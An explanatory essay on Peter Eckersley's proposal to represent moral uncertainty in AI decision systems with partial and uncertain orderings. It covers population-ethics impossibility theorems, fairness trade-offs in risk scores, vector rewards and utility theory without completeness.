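# Encoding Moral Uncertainty in Algorithms with Partial and Uncertain Orderings

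## From one objective to several rankings: the idea and its terms

Most decision-making algorithms score every possible outcome and look for the action that leads to the highest score. The scores settle every comparison between outcomes in advance, including those the designers would be unsure about. In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley proposed that systems making high-stakes ethical decisions should represent this uncertainty explicitly. A system could use one ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes undecided, or several complete rankings with a probability for each. Either way, it would show people the options and their trade-offs and let them choose.

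In January 2019, Karen Hao explained partial and uncertain ordering in MIT Technology Review with a military example. A designer has to tell an algorithm how to rank the lives of friendly soldiers, friendly civilians and enemy soldiers. In the usual design, the designer must give one fixed order, here friendly soldiers first, friendly civilians next and enemy soldiers last, even if the designer is unsure of it or thinks it should not always hold. Under partial ordering, the designer ranks both friendly groups above enemy soldiers but does not rank the friendly groups against each other. Under uncertain ordering, the designer writes two complete lists, both with enemy soldiers last, and assigns a probability of 75% to the list with friendly soldiers first and 25% to the list with friendly civilians first.

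| Comparison | One fixed ranking | Partial order | Uncertain ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly soldiers and friendly civilians | soldiers higher | undecided | soldiers higher with probability 0.75 |
| Friendly soldiers and enemy soldiers | friendly soldiers higher | friendly soldiers higher | friendly soldiers higher with probability 1 |
| Friendly civilians and enemy soldiers | civilians higher | civilians higher | civilians higher with probability 1 |

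The last column gives pairwise probabilities, each of which is the total probability of the lists that place the first outcome above the second. Hao's article describes the 75% as how often someone might prefer the soldiers. Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, interprets the probabilities slightly differently, assuming that one ranking is correct and using them to express doubt about which one it is. Both techniques represent only the doubts that someone has written down. A designer who was also unsure about always placing enemy soldiers last would have to drop a comparison from the partial order or add a third list to the uncertain ordering.

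### Ties and undecided comparisons

Write $x \succeq y$ for "outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$". Checking this in both directions gives four possible results:

- $x \succeq y$ but not $y \succeq x$: $x$ is strictly better.
- $y \succeq x$ but not $x \succeq y$: $y$ is strictly better.
- Both hold: the outcomes tie.
- Neither holds: the outcomes are incomparable.

A ranking is transitive if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$ together guarantee $x \succeq z$. A partial order is a transitive ranking in which some pairs may be incomparable, and a total order is a transitive ranking in which no pair is. (Mathematicians often reserve both names for rankings without ties and say "preorder" where ties can occur. The difference does not matter for the argument.)

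A scalar objective is a function $u$ that assigns one real number to every outcome, and it ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ exactly when $u(x) \ge u(y)$. For any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the fourth result on the list never occurs and every scalar objective produces a total order. In the soldiers example, if enemy soldiers score 0, both friendly groups need positive scores. If those scores differ, one group ranks above the other, and if they match, the groups are tied.

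A tie differs from indecision when one option improves slightly. Suppose saving the friendly soldiers and saving the friendly civilians both score 10. If rescuing the soldiers would also save their vehicle, raising that option's score to 10.1, the algorithm must favour the soldiers, because anything better than one of two tied options is also better than the other. A commander torn between the two groups is unlikely to think the vehicle settles the choice. Eckersley therefore distinguishes being torn between two outcomes from being indifferent between them. If the two rescues are incomparable, saving the soldiers and their vehicle can be better than saving the soldiers alone and still be incomparable with saving the civilians.

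If the set of options is finite, every total order comes from some scalar objective. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University give the theorem that, in this case, a score function represents a ranking exactly when the ranking is total, reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive. One such score for an option is the number of options that it is at least as good as.

With infinitely many options, a total order may have no matching scalar objective. A lexicographic ranking, for example, gives one good absolute priority over another and uses the second only to break ties in the first. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that no standard utility function can represent such a ranking over bundles of two goods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* reports. When the quantities vary continuously, each amount of the first good would need its own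 interval of scores to rank the amounts of the second, and the number line doesn't have room for that many separate intervals. So a scalar objective is a somewhat stronger commitment than a total order, though the two are equivalent for a finite list of options.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

An algorithm can often measure several objectives separately even when nobody can say how to trade them off. Suppose there are four rescue plans. Plan A saves ten soldiers and no civilians, plan B saves four of each, plan C saves no soldiers and ten civilians, and plan D saves three soldiers and four civilians. Plan B dominates plan D because it saves as many civilians and one more soldier. In general, with objectives $f_1, \dots, f_k$, option $x$ dominates option $y$ when $f_i(x) \ge f_i(y)$ for every $i$ and $f_i(x) > f_i(y)$ for at least one. None of the four plans dominates A, B or C, so these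 three make up the Pareto front.

Dominance alone yields a sparse partial order. Piggins and Salles (2007) retell an argument by the economist Amartya Sen about two people and two states of society, X and Y. One person is better off in X and the other in Y, so neither state dominates. But if X is much better for the first person and only slightly worse for the second, a planner could reasonably rank X above Y. A partial order can include judgements like this as well as the rankings that follow from dominance, and the designer decides how many to add.

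Partial orders also change what it means to finish deliberating. Under a total order on a finite set, an option that nothing beats is also at least as good as everything else, but under a partial order it may not be. For example, if dominance supplies the only comparisons, nothing beats plan A, yet plan A is not at least as good as plan C. Sen, in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option that nothing beats "maximal" and one that is at least as good as every alternative "optimal", and argues that sound ethical reasoning can end with a maximal option that is not optimal. If Sen is right, an algorithm that stops at a partial order may have finished its task.

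### Why a comparison may stay undecided

A designer can leave soldiers and civilians unranked for quite different reasons, and the definition of incomparability is the same for all of them.

The designer may not know the right answer. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to morally relevant facts. A morally uncertain person can still hold credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) in the rival principles. The encyclopedia's example is someone who has 49% credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and who could slightly benefit a human being by doing those animals massive harm. An uncertain ordering suits such cases because a correct ranking exists, and the designer can assign probabilities to what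 it is.

The values at stake may also have no common measure. Andersson and Hsieh (2021), in *Incommensurable Values*, apply the word "incommensurable" to values, such as liberty and equality, that people cannot reduce to one scale. They keep "incomparable" for options, such as training as a lawyer or as a philosopher, where neither seems at least as good as the other. Values without a common scale do not always produce incomparable options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a case that the philosopher James Griffin named "trumping", in which any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. The two values have no exchange rate, but a lexicographic ranking can still compare every pair of options. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that philosophers have used "incommensurability" for a jumble of loosely related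 ideas, so it helps to check which one a given argument depends on. Where two options are incomparable, a 75% probability that one ranks higher seems inappropriate, because more knowledge would not uncover a correct ranking. A partial order describes the situation more faithfully.

Rankings can also conflict because people disagree, even if every person whom a decision affects has a complete ranking and no doubts about it. If three-quarters of them put soldiers first, that 75% is a share of people, not anyone's degree of belief. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) treat conflicts between values and conflicts between stakeholders as separate design problems. A system can keep one score for each value, such as personal freedom or environmental impact, or one score for each person. It can also combine the two, with each person weighing the same values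 differently.

This differs from uncertainty about facts, which a scalar objective handles well. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a physician named Jill must treat a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy scores a cure at 100, relief at 90 and death at −100. Drugs B and C each have an expected score of $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-100) = 0$, while drug A has 90, so Jill should prescribe drug A. She has no doubt that a cure is better than relief and that relief is better than death. The military designer, by contrast, could forecast perfectly who would die under each plan and still not know whether soldiers or civilians should come first.

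### Where the proposal came from

Eckersley became known for his work in internet security. He spent twelve years at the digital-rights organisation Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), where he became chief computer scientist. EFF's obituary credits him with starting the work that made encrypted web connections nearly universal, above all through Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites need for encryption. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, he left in 2018 to become director of research at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups. He stayed until 2020, co-founded the AI Objectives Institute in 2021 and died in September 2022.

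Some of the thinking in the paper on impossibility and uncertainty is probably years older than Eckersley's move into AI risk, which the memorial post *Peter Eckersley (1979-2022)* dates to around 2017. The acknowledgments credit his friend Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who died in January 2013, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on moral uncertainty. Eckersley's homepage lists the paper as a poster at NIPS 2017, a large machine-learning conference, and as a paper at the SafeAI workshop in 2019. He posted the full text on the last day of 2018 with the subtitle "or why your AGI should not have a utility function" (AGI is artificial general intelligence).

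Despite the subtitle, most of the systems the paper covers already exist or could soon. They include weapons, software that allocates medical care, and the risk-assessment tools that courts use, which weigh risks to society against harm to individual defendants. They also include bureaucracies that follow fixed rules, even those that use no AI, because an office that applies a written procedure without discretion has committed itself to a ranking much as a program has. Driverless cars choosing which pedestrian to hit, the stock example in public debate, matter less, since MIT Technology Review points out that the dilemma is not a realistic picture of how such cars behave. In the same article, Eckersley advised designers, "Have the system be explicitly unsure".

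### A parallel case against scalar reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from a reward signal, have separately argued against using a single number. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that an agent should receive a vector, with a separate number for each objective. They were replying to David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who hypothesised the same year that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities.

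Part of their reply concerns weighted sums, the usual way to combine several objectives into one. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on soldiers and $1-w$ on civilians, rescue plan A scores $10w$, plan C scores $10(1-w)$ and plan B scores 4. Whatever the weight, either A or C scores at least 5, so plan B never wins, although no plan dominates it. Plan B lies in a dent in the Pareto front, and no linear weighting can select an option there.

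This is an objection to weighted sums, not to all scalar objectives. If each plan is scored by the smaller of its two counts, B wins with 4, while A and C each score 0. That score is still one number per outcome, so it gives a total order. The difficulty for reinforcement learning is that rewards arrive step by step. Vamplew and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that a non-linear score must be applied to the accumulated totals, not to each reward as it comes. If the smaller count is the daily reward, an agent that saves four soldiers on Monday and four civilians on Tuesday earns nothing on either day, but it earns 4 if the score is applied to the two-day total.

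Vamplew and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that an agent which has learned about each objective separately can adjust almost at once when people's priorities change, explain which trade-off it made, and hand a decision back when a situation is too unfamiliar. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against production. If the system cannot reach a responsible person, it could shut down safely, unless the bird flies straight into the production line and leaves no time.

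In practice these proposals overlap with Eckersley's, since both can end with people choosing among several undominated options. But researchers who work on vector rewards often assume that some utility function over the objectives exists, even if nobody can write it down yet, and such a function would rank every option. Eckersley doubts that an acceptable complete ranking exists, because of impossibility theorems from ethics.

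## Why population ethics puts a single ranking in doubt

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, at different levels of welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can meet a short list of conditions that most people find hard to give up. Eckersley's case against total orders rests on these theorems. In all of them, a person's welfare covers their whole life, and a welfare of zero means that the life is neither good nor bad for that person.

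### Four conditions that conflict

The simplest theorem in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* has four conditions. Each applies only when the populations being compared are alike in every other relevant respect.

- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as every population in which welfare is positive but very low.
- Inequality Aversion: take any high, middle and low welfare levels, and any group of people at the high level. For some larger group at the low level, moving everyone in both groups to the middle level gives a population at least as good.
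- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then the equal one is better.
- Dominance Addition: adding people with positive welfare, while also raising the welfare of everyone already there, does not make a population worse.

Quality rules out what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In his version, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

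Now take four populations, where 100 is an excellent life and 1, 2 and 3 are lives barely worth living:

- $A$: $n$ people at 100
- $M$: $n$ people at 101 and $m$ more people at 1
- $P_2$: $n+m$ people, all at 2
- $P_3$: $n+m$ people, all at 3

Let $A$ be a population of the kind that Quality guarantees, so $A$ is at least as good as $P_3$. Egalitarian Dominance makes $P_3$ better than $P_2$. Inequality Aversion makes $P_2$ at least as good as $M$, provided $m$ is large enough. Together these give

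$$A \succeq P_3 \succ P_2 \succeq M,$$

so by transitivity $A$ is better than $M$. But in $M$ the original $n$ people are each slightly better off and the extra $m$ people have lives worth living, so Dominance Addition makes $M$ no worse than $A$. The four conditions contradict each other.

Under a total order, "no worse" means "at least as good", and the four comparisons form a circle. Eckersley calls a proof of this kind a cyclic impossibility theorem, in which several plausible conditions together require a circle of outcomes, each at least as good as the next and at least one strictly better. The proof uses transitivity, but Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, does not assume that every pair of populations is comparable. So a partial order cannot fully meet all four conditions either, though it can leave some of the comparisons undecided where a total order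 has to reverse one of them.

Familiar rules reverse different comparisons. Let $n$ be 10 billion and $m$ be 990 billion, so that $P_2$ and $P_3$ each contain a trillion people.

| Rule | $A$ | $M$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 3 trillion | Quality |
| Average welfare | 100 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Dominance Addition |
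| Total welfare above a critical level of 5 | 0.95 trillion | −3 trillion | −3 trillion | −2 trillion | Dominance Addition |
| Welfare of the best-off person | 100 | 101 | 2 | 3 | Inequality Aversion |

The critical-level rule, from the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up. A huge population of barely worthwhile lives then gets a negative score, so the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But it also implies what Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with miserable lives than people with lives worth living. With a critical level of 5, adding a hundred people at welfare 1 lowers the score by 400, while adding one person at −100 lowers it by only 105.

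The same paper contains an older theorem that Eckersley also uses. Its six conditions require a ranking to satisfy three principles, about dominance, additions and trade-offs, and to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and a preference for unequal populations with less welfare over equal ones with more. Unlike the four-condition theorem, it assumes a total order. Both theorems build on Parfit's mere addition paradox, in which adding people with worthwhile lives seems not to make things worse and evening out welfare then seems to improve them, yet the result seems worse than the starting point.

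### How secure the conditions are

Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, considers Egalitarian Dominance about as uncontroversial as anything in the field. Dominance Addition has more critics. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, acknowledge an egalitarian objection to it. In the example, everyone in $A$ has the same welfare, while in $M$ 99% of people have welfare 1 and the rest have 101. Someone who cares a great deal about equality could think $M$ is worse than $A$, even though the change from $A$ to $M$ harms nobody.

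Inequality Aversion is a weaker condition than its name suggests. Arrhenius and Stefánsson point out that it allows a rule under which a hundred people must rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10. It excludes only rules under which, in some cases, no number of gains to others could outweigh a loss to the best-off.

A designer might still want such a rule. Perhaps lives at 101 contain deep friendships and great art, lives at 2 contain neither, and no quantity of small pleasures makes up for losing them. A lexicographic ranking built on this idea satisfies Quality, Egalitarian Dominance and Dominance Addition, and puts $M$ above $P_2$ however large $m$ is.

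Arrhenius and Stefánsson answer that Inequality Aversion follows from a more modest condition, Non-Elitism. Roughly, a slight loss to one of the best-off people can be outweighed if enough of the worst-off people each gain at least as much. If small steps lead from 101 down to 2, applying Non-Elitism repeatedly justifies the whole move from $M$ to $P_2$. So the defender of great art has to identify a particular small step, perhaps the loss of one minute of life, that no number of equal or larger gains to worse-off people could outweigh.

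The alternative is to deny that a finite series of small steps connects the two levels, an option Thomas (2018) explores in *Some possibilities in population axiology*. Arrhenius and Stefánsson reply that lotteries can supply the missing steps, because a tiny change in the probability of a great good makes only a tiny difference to a lottery's value. elliottthornley (2021), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, also uses risk to supply these steps. These replies make the lexicographic ranking harder to defend, but they require assumptions about how to value risks that the original theorem did not need.

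### Whether real systems face the circle

Eckersley rejects four ways of keeping a total order despite the theorems. One is to argue that the stakes are low because present systems make only small changes to the world. He answers that the same tensions already arise in decisions by bureaucracies and decision-support tools, and that human supervision is only a partial remedy because people miss ethical principles, trust software too much, and make series of decisions that go wrong as a whole. In the circle, for example, a planner might approve a move from $A$ to $M$, then to $P_2$, then to $P_3$, and end up with a population that the planner would never have chosen over $A$ directly.

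But a circle of this kind only arises when a choice affects how many people will ever exist. $M$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ are all the same size, and ranking them by total welfare satisfies both Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance. The circle comes from comparing them with $A$, which is a different size. Most of the systems that worry Eckersley rarely make such comparisons. Welfare covers a whole life, so a soldier who dies at twenty still belongs to the population, but with a shorter life. A weapon or a triage program that decides who survives is therefore comparing populations of the same size, leaving aside any children the survivors might have.

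Eckersley also argues that the theorems apply to measures governments already use, such as the quality-adjusted life year, which Britain's National Health Service uses to count years of life weighted by how good they are. Whether the theorems apply there depends on whose years the service counts. If it credits fertility treatment with all the years that the resulting child will live, it is valuing additional people and must take a position on conditions like Quality. It doesn't have to take one if it counts only its current patients' years.

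Quality is persuasive because the gap between welfare levels of 100 and 3 is so wide. Few people would insist that some town with welfare at 60 must be at least as good as every larger town at 55, and most real policy choices are of that sort. In his dissertation, *Future Generations* (2000), Arrhenius declines to argue that anyone faces the paradoxes today, because showing it would take a great deal of work in economics, history, environmental science and other fields. He is interested in them because people test moral views against their intuitions about hypothetical cases, and these intuitions appear to be inconsistent.

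So the theorem is a weak objection to a triage program with a fixed list of patients. It is a stronger objection to a system that can choose among very different futures, because a powerful search might find the options where the ranking violates a condition people care about. Eckersley's list includes open-ended autonomous AI, the case his argument fits best.

### Fairness in risk scores

In criminal justice, impossibility results bear on tools that courts use now. Eckersley cites two 2017 papers, one by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan and the other by Alexandra Chouldechova, as a sign that there are impossibility theorems about fairness too. These results differ in structure from Arrhenius's.

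Suppose a tool flags defendants who are likely to reoffend, and it is used on two groups of 100 defendants. In one group 50 people reoffend, and in the other 20 do. The designer wants 80% of the people flagged in each group to be actual reoffenders, so that a flag means the same thing in both. The designer also wants the tool to catch 80% of the reoffenders in each group.

In the group with 50 reoffenders, the tool must flag 40 of them and 10 people who would not reoffend. In the group with 20 reoffenders, it must flag 16 of them and 4 people who would not. The rate of false alarms among people who would not reoffend is then 10 out of 50, or 20%, in one group and 4 out of 80, or 5%, in the other. In general, if $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of flagged people who reoffend and $t$ the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, then

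$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t.$$

If $v$ and $t$ are the same for both groups but $p$ is not, the false alarm rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false alarms or flags nobody who reoffends. Chouldechova's result has this form. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove a similar conflict for risk scores between the requirement that a given score mean the same risk in each group and the requirement that average scores match across groups, both among people who reoffend and among people who do not.

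Each criterion is a test that a tool passes or fails, and no tool passes them all. This does not create a circle in which one tool is better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. A court could rank every available tool, for instance by a weighted sum of false alarms and missed reoffenders. People might object to the weights, but the ranking would be transitive. The results therefore support Eckersley's broader point that worthwhile objectives conflict, but his proofs about circles do not apply to them. He also conjectures that studying freedom, knowledge and other values as closely as welfare would produce similar theorems.

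### Learning the ranking from people

Another way to keep a total order is to let the system learn it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine works alongside a person and infers the person's values from their behaviour, so nobody has to write down an objective. Eckersley thinks learning from people is probably wise but does not solve the problem. A learned total order must still break one of the conditions, and the people supervising the training will bring the same conflicts into their answers.

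Suppose people compare the populations in pairs and prefer $A$ to $P_3$, $P_3$ to $P_2$, $P_2$ to $M$ and $M$ to $A$. A standard method gives each population a score and models the probability of preferring one to another as a logistic function of the difference in their scores. The four differences around this cycle add up to zero, whatever the scores are. If the data contain equal numbers of the four judgements, the best fit gives every population the same score. The system would then treat the populations as tied, despite people's firm preferences, and any small bonus added to one score would settle the choice between them.

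If people answered one of the four questions less often than the other three, the best fit would reverse their answer to that question. The moral principle the system violates would then depend on an accident of data collection, and the designer might never notice.

This assumes that people choose in circles. Eckersley reports no experiment showing that they do, and people who saw all four comparisons side by side might revise one of their answers. He also warns that, even if people do not choose in circles, methods that pool the preferences of existing people may build in a bias towards those people, since future people have no behaviour to learn from.

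### Setting an exchange rate

A designer could instead decide how much one objective is worth in terms of another. Eckersley objects that a fixed rate between total and average welfare makes no conceptual sense, and that one of them will swamp the other. Such a rate is easy to write down, but the swamping does happen. Suppose the score is average welfare plus total welfare divided by 10 billion. In population $A$, each part contributes 100, for a score of 200. In $P_3$, the average contributes 3 and the total contributes 300, so $P_3$ wins with 303 and the Repugnant Conclusion returns.

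More elaborate formulas run into the same difficulty. Eckersley points out that the total can enter through any increasing curve, and as long as the curve has no upper limit, a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives will come out ahead. He makes a similar complaint about imaginary parliaments in which moral theories vote. (Arrow's theorem, about combining many people's rankings into one, is a separate obstacle.)

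The economist Yew-Kwang Ng devised a rule that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by putting an upper limit on the value of population size. It multiplies average welfare by a factor that grows with the population, but each additional person adds less to the factor than the one before. Arrhenius works through a case in which the first person adds 1, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81. If the population starts as one person with welfare 100, adding two people at 1 lowers the average to 34 and raises the factor to 2.71, for a score of about 92. Adding one person at −1 instead gives an average of 49.5 and a factor of 1.9, for a score of about 94. The rule therefore ranks adding one person whose life is worse than nothing above adding two people whose lives are barely worth living.

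A designer can still use an exchange rate, but any rate they choose will break one of the conditions, and they may not realise which until someone works through the extreme cases.

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The remaining response is to choose openly which unwelcome condition to accept. Eckersley grants that philosophers often do this, but argues that building such a condition into a system would be irresponsible at present, because the question is so uncertain and there is so little political agreement about it.

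Quality is the obvious candidate to give up. Huemer (2008), in *In defence of repugnance*, offers four lines of argument that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. He maintains that the only thing supporting the opposing view is an intuition, which several distorting factors may have shaped. He also argues that this intuition is among the best candidates for revision, because the theories philosophers have built to avoid the conclusion have even stranger consequences. The critical-level rule and Ng's rule give that last argument some support, since they favour adding miserable lives.

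Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) are more cautious in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*. The 29 philosophers and economists agree that a theory of population ethics can be acceptable even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Some of them believe the conclusion, some are unsure, and some doubt that it makes sense.

Dropping Quality removes the circle, because ranking populations by total welfare satisfies the other three conditions. Thomas presents the theorem as a proof that Egalitarian Dominance, Inequality Aversion and Dominance Addition together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Dean Spears, who signed the 2021 statement, commented on elliottthornley's post that a satisfactory population ethics is possible if it doesn't have to avoid the conclusion, and elliottthornley agreed that a theory that implies it could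 still be satisfactory.

Arrhenius replies that ranking by total welfare also implies what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population includes people in torment. For example, a billion people at −100 together with 400 billion people at 3 have a total welfare of 1.1 trillion, more than population $A$'s 1 trillion. Someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, perhaps because suffering deserves extra weight. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius replaces Quality with a condition only slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and argues that it still conflicts with four others, including Egalitarian Dominance and Non-Elitism. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and repaired it for a slightly weaker result, which he considers not much less repugnant.

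So someone who wants to give suffering extra weight and keep the other conditions cannot fully avoid the problem by giving up Quality. Giving it up does work for someone willing to rank populations by total welfare alone, even when the higher-ranked population includes people in torment. That position is consistent, and the theorems cannot refute it. Moberger argues in *Impossible Ethics* that such results support neither the view that there are no objective moral facts nor a general distrust of moral intuitions. One complete ranking of populations may be correct, in which case at least one of the conditions is false.

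Eckersley's remaining argument is more modest than the word "impossibility" suggests. The 2021 statement undermines the claim that every complete ranking is unacceptable, but it also confirms that experts disagree about which one to accept. That disagreement makes it rash to build a single answer into a system with power over other people's lives.

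## Partial orders: leaving some comparisons undecided

A designer who does not want to build a contested ranking into a system can leave those comparisons undecided. Eckersley does this in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* by letting the function that compares two outcomes return "incomparable" as well as "better", "worse" and "equal".

Like equality, incomparability works in both directions, so if $x$ is incomparable with $y$, then $y$ is incomparable with $x$. But incomparability, unlike equality, isn't transitive, as small improvements show.

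### The small-improvement test

When someone ranks neither $A$ nor $B$ above the other, improving one of them slightly can show whether they regard the two as tied. If $A$ and $B$ are tied, a slightly better version of $A$, called $A^+$, must be better than $B$. A person who still cannot rank $A^+$ above $B$ therefore did not regard $A$ and $B$ as tied. The commander's vehicle was a small improvement of this kind.

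In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) applies the same idea to careers. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. But being the less successful writer is worse than being the more successful one. So "not worse than" is not transitive, although "at least as good as" is.

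Parfit adds that an option can be better in one way and not worse in any other without being better overall. A filter that removes dominated options therefore has to check that another option is at least as good on every objective before it discards one. If it checks only that the other option is "not worse", and one objective is itself only partly ordered, as quality of life might be, it will discard options that nothing dominates.

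The test can mislead when people fail to notice small differences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who values everything on one scale but can tell two options apart only if their values differ by more than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and $A$, $B$ and $A^+$ are worth 9.4, 10 and 10.6. The person can see that $A^+$ is better than $A$ but cannot tell either from $B$, so the test wrongly suggests that the person does not value all three on one scale.

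A second improvement shows the mistake. To be noticeably better than $A^+$, the next version must be worth more than 11.6, and the person can tell an option worth that much apart from $B$. In general, two options that both seem level with $B$ are at most two thresholds apart, but two noticeable improvements in a row add up to more than two thresholds. If someone is still undecided after both improvements, a fixed threshold on a single scale cannot be the reason.

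The test rules out a tie, but the person may still be undecided because they don't know which option is better. For example, a doctor who has no idea whether treatment $B$ is much better or much worse than treatment $A$ will stay undecided after several small improvements to $A$, even though one treatment is in fact better.

### Several utility functions in place of one

One utility function cannot represent a partial order with incomparable options, but a set of them can. Given a set $U$ of functions, the rule is

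$$A \succeq B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(A) \ge u(B) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

If every function gives $A$ at least as high a value as $B$, and at least one gives $A$ a higher value, $A$ ranks above $B$. If some functions give $A$ the higher value and others give $B$ the higher value, the two options are incomparable.

Suppose a designer is sure that a soldier's life is worth between half and twice as much as a civilian's, but cannot be more exact. With $s$ soldiers and $c$ civilians saved, the two extremes are $u_1 = 2s + c$ and $u_2 = s + 2c$. The table applies them to the four rescue plans from earlier and a new plan, E.

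| Plan | Soldiers saved | Civilians saved | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| E | 7 | 3 | 17 | 13 |

Plans A and C are incomparable because $u_1$ is higher for A and $u_2$ is higher for C. They stay incomparable even if plan A saves an eleventh soldier, which raises its values to 22 and 11. Plan E ranks above plan B because it scores higher on both functions, even though it saves one fewer civilian. Dominance alone would leave E and B unranked, but the designer's rough limits on the exchange rate are enough to rank them.

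The idea is as old as modern utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that people might not be able to compare every pair of options. They suggested that a vector of utilities could then replace the single number, but did not work out the details. The game theorist Robert Aumann took up the problem in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962), developing a theory that does not assume that any two options are comparable. One of its theorems was false as stated, but Aumann (1964) showed in a correction with the same title that it holds when a finite number of linear functions defines the ranking, as in the table.

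Aumann looked for a single function that respects the partial order, giving a higher number to whatever ranks higher and equal numbers to ties. One example is the sum $2u_1 + u_2$, which scores plans A to E at 50, 36, 40, 31 and 47. It correctly ranks E above B and B above D. But it also ranks A above C, a judgement the designer never made, and the scores don't show this. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo 2002), apparently a pseudonymous draft of a paper that appeared two years later, identifies this as the main drawback of Aumann's approach. Maximising the single function leads to an option that nothing beats, here plan A. A system that offers people a menu needs the full set of functions, which also identifies C and E.

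Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, published the general result for rankings of lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A set of utility functions represents such a ranking if one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. When the possible outcomes form a finite list, and in many infinite cases, such a set exists exactly when the ranking is transitive and satisfies independence and continuity. Independence requires that if lottery $p$ is at least as good as $q$, this remains true after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity requires that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the lottery that the first sequence approaches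 is at least as good as the one that the second approaches.

The set is not unique, but the theorem limits how much it can vary. Multiplying a function by a positive number, adding a constant to it, or including a weighted sum of functions already in the set does not change the ranking. So the designer only has to list $u_1$ and $u_2$ to represent every exchange rate between a half and two.

Because of independence, a coin toss between plans A and C ranks above plan B even though neither A nor C does on its own, which a designer might not want. The coin toss has an expected value of 15 on both functions, while B scores 12 on both. Someone who values B because it is certain to save people from both groups could add a third function equal to the smaller of the two counts. B scores 4 on this function and the coin toss scores 0, so the two become incomparable. The new function also undoes the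 ranking of E above B, since E scores 3. Adding a function can make a firm comparison undecided, but it can never make an undecided comparison firm.

### Parity and vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what the fourth value means. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a positive relation different from being better, worse or equal. Parfit credits her with an example about Einstein and Bach. Scientists and composers can be compared as geniuses, because Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, though people asked to choose between Bach and Einstein may reply that no such comparison is possible. It would also be odd to conclude that the two were exactly equal. Parfit calls such things "imprecisely equal" and holds that the imprecision would remain even if people knew all the facts and used perfectly precise concepts.

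The philosopher John Broome takes vagueness more seriously. "Better than" may have a blurred boundary, as "bald" does, so it may be neither true nor false that one option is better than another. If the two are on a par, it is false that either is better. According to a review of his book *Weighing Lives*, Broome argues that vagueness cannot occur together with incommensurateness, his word for when two options are not equally good but neither is better.

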